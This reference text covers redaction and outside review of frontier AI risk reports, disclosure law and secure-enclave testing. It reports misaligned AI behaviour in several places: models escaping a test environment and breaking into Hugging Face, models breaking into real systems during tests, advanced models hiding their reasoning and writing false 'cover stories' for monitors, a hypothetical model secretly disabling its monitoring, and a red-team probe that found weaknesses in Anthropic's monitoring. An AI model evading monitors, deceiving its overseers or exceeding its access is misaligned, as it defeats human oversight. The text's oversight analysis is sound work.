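
Anthropic holds the evidence about its own models and publishes edited risk reports, whereas in the dispute over Fable 5 the government held evidence that Anthropic could not be sure it had seen. Since 2025, Anthropic has shared fuller versions of its reports with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California non-profit that tests AI models. In October 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker in light of material left out of the public version.

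Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, argues that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe is low. It covers four kinds of danger, including *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for that risk from "very low" to "low". The public version includes unfavorable information, such as this change and a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse.

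The argument about misalignment has eight main claims. Some are about the models, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Others are about the company, such as the claim that it would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some models were misaligned. The claims about the company depend partly on monitoring what the models do when Anthropic's staff use them. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, which is not an outside reviewer.

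### How a company redacts a report

Anthropic removes passages from its own risk reports before publishing them, and its agreements with METR have also let it remove passages from METR's reviews. A developer usually removes a passage for one of four reasons, illustrated here with invented examples.

| Ground | A passage the company might remove | What it could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A transcript in which the model gives useful advice on making a weapon | The subject, the experts' grade and the level of risk |
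| Security | The kinds of behaviour that monitoring fails to catch | How often monitoring failed in tests |
| Trade secrets | How a new training method speeds up research | A rough estimate of the speed-up |
| Third parties | The name of a company whose network a model entered | The harm done, and whether the company knows |

The third column follows a rule that Charnock and colleagues propose for outside assessments, under which a developer may redact sensitive facts but may not hide a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The rule is hardest to apply to security findings. A finding that monitoring misses a certain kind of behaviour is useful to an attacker and embarrassing to the company, so redacting it can both protect security and hide bad news. Publishing the result while redacting the method usually solves the problem, because an attacker learns very little from a failure rate.

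The way a company marks a redaction also affects what readers can learn. If it deletes a paragraph without marking the deletion, readers won't know to ask about it. A black bar shows them that something is missing, and a note such as "two paragraphs removed for security; they describe failures of monitoring" also tells them the subject and the reason. METR puts a redaction summary at the top of its recent reviews, where it states what the developer had the right to redact and whether the missing material affected METR's conclusions.

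### The reviews from 2025 to May 2026

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety policy. They assessed Anthropic's models as of summer 2025 and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report on 28 October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

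Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other unpublished evidence, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR could therefore judge the redactions as well as the argument. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment, and both organisations revised their documents during the process.

The next round covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to a later review by METR (2026).

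The text changed during that round, so METR published two reviews in March 2026, one of the 11 February version and one of a 3 March revision. METR (2026) expected the public report to match the later version in content, and promised another review if further changes materially affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a company could change its report after getting approval and before publishing it.

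In May METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument about the risk that models could take over research and development from people. Anthropic rated the risk very low, partly because of a survey of how its staff used Claude. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR agreed with the report's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of what it had learned after Opus 4.6 was released. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. A reader told only that METR agreed would not know that the company's argument had not persuaded METR.

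### The October 2026 verdict

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers that section of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

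A verdict based on that reasoning does not stay valid for long. If a model is safe because it cannot do much harm, a more capable successor may not be. Monitoring that reliably catches misbehaviour may also keep the next model safe, at least until that model learns to avoid the monitors. A legislator deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's safeguards next year would therefore need METR's reasons as well as its conclusion.

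The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The withheld evidence weakened Anthropic's case, although readers often assume that a company's secret evidence would support it. The public learned this only through the reviewer.

Such a gap can arise even when every published statement is true. Suppose a company tests its monitoring 30 times and publishes 20 of the results, in which the monitoring catches misbehaviour 18 times. It withholds the other ten, in which the monitoring catches only four, because they would show attackers what to avoid. The public report shows a success rate of 90%, but the rate across all the tests is 22 out of 30, or 73%. Such omissions are likely to make monitoring look better than it is, because its failures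 are more useful to attackers than its successes.

Anthropic may have had a good security reason for withholding its real examples. Such a reason would justify hiding how the monitoring failed, but not letting readers believe that the monitoring worked better than it did.

### What a veto does to a review

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company's feedback led to minor clarifications and an improvement in method, but didn't change any of their conclusions.

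If a company can veto publication of a review, readers who see no review can't tell whether the company suppressed one or never asked for one. The veto has less effect on the credibility of a favourable review, because the company would have published that anyway. A veto is more dangerous if the company can quietly try several reviewers and publish only a favourable review. The hypothetical reviewer from earlier in this reference wrongly approved 10% of dangerous models. With three such reviewers working independently, the chance that at least one would approve a dangerous model is 27%.

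A reviewer who knows about the veto may also soften the text to get it published. Harsh criticism that is published anyway is therefore fairly strong evidence that the reviewer meant it. Anthropic also deserves credit for letting METR publish a finding that Anthropic's own report had left out.

However, the review came late, 67 days after the public report. Until then, decision makers had only Anthropic's account of the evidence. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had already published a system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

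### More access and more redaction

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). The company would have no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

METR published the first results on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

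METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The three reviews from autumn 2026 show how the terms changed.

| | Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Misalignment, 20 October | AI research, 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Information from Anthropic, plus a few METR tests | Internal version of the August report | Extensive unpublished company data |
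| Anthropic's rights over the text | Could review and edit it | Could veto or redact it | Could redact non-public information |
| Outcome | METR approved the final text | No redactions | Most of the key evidence redacted |

The November readers had a better-informed reviewer than the October readers, but could see less of the information behind the review. To help them, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

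Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". The motive could be commercial, or it could be safety, since faster progress elsewhere might make everyone's models more dangerous. Neither motive is evidence that the redacted material was reassuring.

The same day, METR released a second document on the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. That could be the more useful finding for an official, because an early warning is supposed to prompt preparation before the risk becomes high.

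Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in September that evidence like this should be public. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) said that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions without having to trust evaluators' judgement. Cotra added that publishing the evidence would let rival developers copy safety methods that work, and would expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to their hosts.

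The November assessment fell well short of that ideal. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. So readers had to trust METR's judgement on the sort of question Cotra wanted them to assess for themselves. Cotra had acknowledged that companies would need some redactions to protect intellectual property. She also thought evaluators should spend less effort checking companies' existing safety claims, many of which are too vague to verify, and more on producing new evidence.

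### How far to trust METR

In September, after Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators, the blogger SE Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Gyges wrote that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no powers that Anthropic couldn't take away.

The first charge rests partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that a financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Readers can allow for these ties because METR disclosed them, but the problem remains.

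Payment is less of a concern than access. METR carried out its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose, but it could lose access. An evaluator that annoys a developer may get only the public version of the next model, and only the developer can supply the missing evidence. METR's harsh criticism in May and October suggests that this pressure has not silenced it, although readers cannot know what it would have written under an agreement that Anthropic could not revoke.

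Six people with broad access can examine much more than they could by reading a report, but they still have to choose what to examine. METR's October and November reviews of the August report together covered misalignment and automated research. They did not cover chemical and biological risks, and therefore left out the classifier gap that Anthropic had disclosed. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had the power to request an external review but had not used it.

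A reviewer can also depend on the developer for facts, and so share the developer's mistakes. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access.

Preparing for a review can reveal evidence the developer has missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or greater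 severity.

### Levels of evaluator access

"METR reviewed it" can mean anything from reading a document to working inside the company for months. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access so that evaluators can say more precisely what they were able to do.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
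|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | A model that is significantly more capable |
| AL3 | White-box: inspect all the internal workings and train the model further | Comprehensive | A very large jump in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

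The paper links the levels to the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

More access mainly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability. A black-box tester may see a model fail a task and conclude that it lacks the ability, when further training might have revealed it. But a careless or malicious evaluator who can train the model could also learn how to defeat the safeguards, or use an unrestricted model to plan an attack.

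The paper also has categories for testing time, from no access before release to more than 20 business days. According to the paper, Britain's AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week to test an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short deadline leaves little time to repeat a surprising result or build a new test.

On this scale, METR had black-box access to Mythos 5.1, although it could also read the model's reasoning and received more than minimal information. Its October review of the August report involved no model testing. Both reviews were useful, but neither could have established how well Anthropic's monitoring worked in practice. The three levels describe access to a model, and monitoring depends on the company's own systems and staff.

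### Embedded assessments

In an *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to its employees'. METR carried out the first at a leading AI developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. METR called one "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an evaluator reading a polished account of the system would probably have missed it.

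Banks and nuclear plants have used this approach for decades, with banks hosting government examiners and plants hosting inspectors. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank must give inspectors secure offices with a lockable room and read-only access to relevant systems. Charnock and colleagues argue that such an arrangement can be safer than sending sensitive files or passwords to an outside organisation. They suggest giving evaluators company-managed devices, recording what they open, and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor. With a strict waiting period, an evaluator might pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

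They want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and to receive anything else they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. Assessments should run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The company should then publish which recommendations it will adopt. Evaluators should take serious unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body and, if that fails, eventually to a government agency.

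Anthropic's November terms met some of these conditions. METR could state its conclusions and disclose that they depended on missing evidence. But Anthropic could cut anything that was not already public, which includes nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Under a narrower right to redact, such as the one Charnock and colleagues favour, the company might have to name a specific harm for each cut.

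Their paper also mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would in effect restore the veto. If a developer insists on one, the evaluators should at least be free to announce that the developer has used it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google have also given METR unpublished information. Both took part with Anthropic and Meta in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has a single redaction statement for all four, which says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company had redacted further information that was important to METR's conclusions. This is useful, but readers must rely on METR's judgment of what was important.

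The companies' general policies let each developer decide whether to use outside evaluators. OpenAI's commits it to working with them "when available and feasible", while Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's refer to external evaluation "as appropriate".

OpenAI has hosted one embedded assessment, after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They obtained a more complete set of transcripts and asked how OpenAI had assembled the data. But they could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to delegate a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since promised outside evaluators access like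 that of employees.

### Deciding and logging restrictions

Reviewers can report a bad redaction only after a company has made it. Navaie's proposed public log of withheld material is part of a procedure for deciding what to withhold. The procedure has four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access for approved outsiders, and delayed release. Anyone who wants to restrict information hazards would follow these steps.

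1. A committee considers the request. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. If the research will justify releasing a model or a government decision, the committee must be a standing body that keeps minutes.
2. The members complete and sign a form. It states who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or controlled access could reduce it. It also gives the level of disclosure and a date or condition for reconsidering it. If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to reject the restriction.
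3. The committee adds an entry to the public log, naming its members and giving the level of disclosure.
4. Outsiders can challenge a restriction as too broad or out of date, or challenge the committee as insufficiently independent. At least half of the members who hear the challenge must be new to the case.

Naming the committee's members gives critics someone to question and gives the members a reason to be careful. The procedure is less independent than it looks because the lead researcher, who may want to protect the study's reputation, sits on the committee. In a company, the internal safety team can replace the outside expert when the subject is proprietary, but important safety claims still need a named external reviewer.

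The form's question about who could misuse the material makes sense for a transcript about weapons but not for a trade secret. A company might therefore be tempted to describe a trade secret as dangerous. Separate labels for danger and commercial secrecy would let outsiders count how often a company gives each as its reason for withholding material.

If Anthropic had logged its August restriction this way, the entry might have read: "Controlled access. Withheld: examples of monitoring failures. Reconsider on 1 February 2027." Three people would have signed it. The public would have known what was missing, but not that those examples made the monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

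Adding a line to the log such as "The withheld examples weaken the report's claims about monitoring" could fix that, and it would tell an attacker almost nothing. A company has a reason to omit or soften such a line, so an outside reviewer who has read the full text should write it.

The date for reconsideration would be especially useful here because a company can usually fix a weakness in its monitoring, as it can a software flaw. After testing the fix, the company could publish the example, and outsiders could judge how serious the problem had been.

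## Laws that require a public version and a confidential version

METR has read unredacted risk reports only because Anthropic agreed to show them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have rules on what developers must publish and what they must tell officials in confidence. The three state laws let developers redact their public documents and don't require them to give the government the full text. Under the EU's code of practice, developers give officials nearly everything but publish much less.

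California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match it, and Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026. All three cover developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Models trained with less computation fall outside these laws, even if their test results are alarming. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

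The state laws deal with *catastrophic risk*, the foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. To count, the incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by the code's chairs on the Future of Life Institute's website.

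### What the four texts require

The state laws require large developers to publish a *framework*, which explains how they test for catastrophic risk and respond to it, and a *transparency report* on each new model. The EU code calls for a framework and a much more detailed *model report*. The entries below are based on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

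| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | Published July 2025 |
| Public gets | Framework; transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Only the authority gets | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Same | Same | Full framework and model report; incident reports |
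| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Same | Same | Public summaries: commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards. Authority's model report: only what national security law requires |
| Must the developer describe and justify them? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Same | Same | Not in the public summaries |
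| How long the developer keeps the full text | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years; for the audit report, as long as the model is deployed plus 5 years | Supporting records for at least 10 years after release |
| Who may compare the versions | Nobody named | Nobody named | The auditor | The EU's AI Office |

State regulators read the same redacted frameworks and transparency reports as everyone else, and they receive a separate set of documents in confidence. An attorney general could probably obtain the unredacted text in a lawsuit, and it should still exist because of the five-year retention rule, but someone would first have to suspect that the public version was misleading.

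Earlier drafts of the New York and California laws went further. New York's original bill would have let the attorney general read the unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. One version of California's SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Its paper also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

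Embarrassment is not a permitted reason for redaction. The state laws also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The imaginary company that withheld its monitoring's worst test results might well have broken this rule, but only someone who could read both the public and confidential versions would find out.

In Europe the AI Office can make that comparison. A model report must include all relevant test results, explain how testers elicited the model's abilities, and describe the limits of its safeguards. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the developer can't choose only flattering transcripts. But if 10% of the answers in a test were dangerous, five random samples would include a dangerous one only 41% of the time, while fifty would do so more than 99%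 of the time. The AI Office can ask for more than five.

European legislators and the public still depend on what the AI Office chooses to tell them. The code binds only the companies that sign it, so it can't require the AI Office to say whether a public summary is faithful to the full report.

### A dangerous test result before release

Suppose a large developer finds on 1 March 2028 that an unreleased model has exceeded the danger threshold the developer set for help with biological weapons. The developer keeps using the model internally and releases it with stronger safeguards on 1 September.

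The test result is not an incident under any of the four regimes. The state laws define a *critical safety incident* as one of four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

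A high score on a biology test fits none of these, so California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois don't apply. The EU's deadlines also depend on actual events. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

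Deception by a model can be a reportable incident in California, New York and Illinois even if nobody gets hurt, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. If a model secretly disabled its monitoring during ordinary programming work, and the developer discovered this on 1 March, the developer might have to report it by 4 March in New York and Illinois and by 16 March in California. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

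An earlier New York State Senate text had a broader category for events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The category was still limited to listed kinds of event, so a test score alone might not have qualified.

The deadlines for ordinary reports give the following timetable for the biology result.

| Date in 2028 | State officials | EU AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
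| 1 March: the model passes the threshold | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| By 1 June: next quarterly summary | Perhaps a confidential summary | Perhaps a general forecast | Nothing |
| 1 September: release | The public version | The full model report, or an interim one | A summary of the assessment and its results, possibly redacted |
| By 22 September | Nothing new | The full report, if the AI Office accepted a delay | Nothing new |

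State officials might not hear of the result in June because the quarterly summaries cover catastrophic risk from the company's *internal use* of its models. A company could argue that a test of whether customers might use a model to make a weapon belongs in the transparency report instead. In California, a developer can also choose another reasonable schedule and need only inform the state in writing, while New York and Illinois have to agree to a new schedule.

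The AI Office might have some warning that such a model was coming. The EU code requires developers to estimate in their frameworks when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached. They must also update the report on their most capable released model every six months, with some exceptions, and describe in general terms how future models may differ. These requirements don't oblige them to send the March result before release.

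If the company never released the model, these rules would not require it to tell the public about the result. It couldn't avoid the state rules by limiting the release to selected partners, because giving outsiders a model to use counts as deploying it, unless they receive it mainly to evaluate it.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. This is the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. It can make the auditor read this material on company premises, forbid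 notes and copies, and require confidentiality.

The audit covers the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports, misleading statements and redactions. An auditor could therefore check whether a blacked-out passage was a trade secret and whether the developer had described it fairly. In the biology example, the auditor could find the March result and check whether the company then took the precautions it had promised in its framework. But the act doesn't require the auditor to test the model or judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer could pass by keeping weak promises. The audit also need not cover the rules on reporting incidents, which are in a different section.

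The auditor's report must describe any material failures to comply, assess the company's internal controls, and identify the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The auditor can compare both versions of the company's documents, but the company can then redact the auditor's findings. The act gives officials no explicit right to demand the unredacted report, but it exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

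During the debate in May, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. According to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, amendments then clarified who could serve as one. The final text requires auditors to have relevant expertise, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Latham & Watkins expect few qualified candidates at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety specialists may lack audit experience or independence.

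A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for counting as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. Damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the penalty.

### Enforcement and official summaries

Of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, only California's had taken effect by early December 2026. The AI Office's enforcement powers begin in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

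California's first annual summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. All three must combine and anonymise incident information and omit anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security. Because there are only a handful of large developers, even a short description might identify the company, so the states may publish little more than a count. Officials can choose whether to share individual incident reports with other parts of government, including the legislature in California and Illinois.

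A count would still be useful, although a low one would be ambiguous. If California reported no incidents for 2026, that could mean nothing had met the narrow definition, companies hadn't noticed an incident, or they hadn't reported one. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

### Employees as a channel

When a company withholds something improperly, its own staff are most likely to know. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a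 catastrophic risk.

In the biology example, passing the threshold might not be enough to justify a protected report. But if the company kept using the model without the precautions in its framework, it would be breaking the law, and an employee could report that before anyone was hurt.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't automatically get to see it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

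Illinois has similar protections and amended its general whistleblower law to cover good-faith reports of violations of the new act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York's final law has no whistleblower section. The EU code leaves the subject largely to existing European whistleblower law.

The lists of protected recipients in California and Illinois don't include journalists. Even so, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, cites more than two dozen sources who described internal debates about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees reportedly no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Sources said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for human monitors. Some insiders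 thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied in its statement that employees were worried.

The report is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies. Public events also support part of it. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased model, and unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the companies clearly have systems more powerful than those they sell.

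The article is much weaker evidence about how dangerous any particular model is. It doesn't identify the models or give test scores, and readers can't tell how many sources saw the results themselves and how many heard about them from colleagues. Twenty-five people repeating one alarming internal memo would add little evidence beyond the memo itself. The number of sources is also weaker evidence when a company is large. If two firms employed 10,000 people between them, and 1% would call the models too dangerous whatever the tests found, a reporter could find 100 such people.

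The sources' motives are also hard to judge. Employees who own shares could lose money if their company held back a product, which is a reason to take their warnings seriously. But stories about models too powerful to release can impress investors, as critics have complained since GPT-2.

Officials can follow up such testimony in ways that readers cannot. In California, the deception the sources described might count as a critical safety incident if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. The state's Office of Emergency Services can look for it in the incident reports and in the confidential summaries that large developers have had to submit since January, and can ask the companies why if it finds nothing.

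## Secret tests on secret models inside secure enclaves

The Illinois audit doesn't require anyone to test a model, and audit laws don't remove an obstacle to testing by outsiders. An evaluator with a set of hazardous biology questions won't want to send them to the developer, because the answers are dangerous and the developer might train its next model on them. The developer won't want to hand over its model, which may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train and which a thief could misuse, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out. A legislator who sees neither the questions nor the model still wants to know that the stated test was run on the stated model.

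*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark questions. A developer can promise not to record an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator can't easily check whether the developer kept that promise.

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's operator can't read the data inside. The evaluator and the developer can both send their secrets there.

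### How an enclave runs the test

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to make a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. A test could then run as follows, combining the procedure of Trask and colleagues with a similar one built at the University of Cambridge and described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

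1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that will run and on what may leave the enclave, such as a single score.
2. One of them rents a suitable machine and starts the software. The hardware computes a hash of each layer as it loads.
3. The hardware signs a statement of these hashes, called an *attestation*. The statement includes a random number that the person checking it has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old one.
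4. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. If any of them differ, it sends nothing.
5. The developer encrypts its model and the evaluator encrypts its questions, using keys that the enclave can recover but the machine's operator can't. They send both to the enclave.
6. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their hashes and runs the test.
7. The hardware signs a second statement, which links the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the test code. The enclave releases the score and the statement, then shuts down and erases everything else.

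Either side may also want to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues would let that side black out passages if a program confirms that the hidden passages use only operations from an approved list. The list could include adding two tables of numbers but not sending data over a network.

| | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | That the agreed code ran; the score, if both sides agree to share it | The questions and answers |
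| Evaluator | The score | The model's parameters |
| Cloud company | How long the machine ran and roughly how much data moved | The model, the questions or the answers |
| Legislator | That a model with one hash got this score on a test with another hash | What the model and the test are, except from the two sides |

The evaluator can reduce the legislator's uncertainty by privately showing the questions to a second expert, who recomputes the hash and confirms that the enclave used them.

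Limiting the output to a score also protects the model. A score from 0 to 200 carries less than eight bits of information, much less than full written answers, so a dishonest evaluator couldn't use it to smuggle out billions of parameters.

### The trials so far

The non-profit OpenMined develops PySyft, free software that lets organisations run approved code on data they can't see. In 2024 it tried an enclave test with Anthropic and Britain's AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for AISI's secret questions. The enclave, in Microsoft's cloud, used an Nvidia H100 GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models.

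In the pilot, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. The model and the questions were both public, so the pilot tested the procedure without putting a real secret at risk.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Their enclaves ran on ordinary processors without a GPU. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave, and the cost per token was about 48 times higher. Running without a GPU made the test about 22 times as expensive, and the enclave roughly doubled that cost.

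They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the less compressed version on the GPU. Part of the gap came from other differences in the set-up, but testing a compressed model could make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is.

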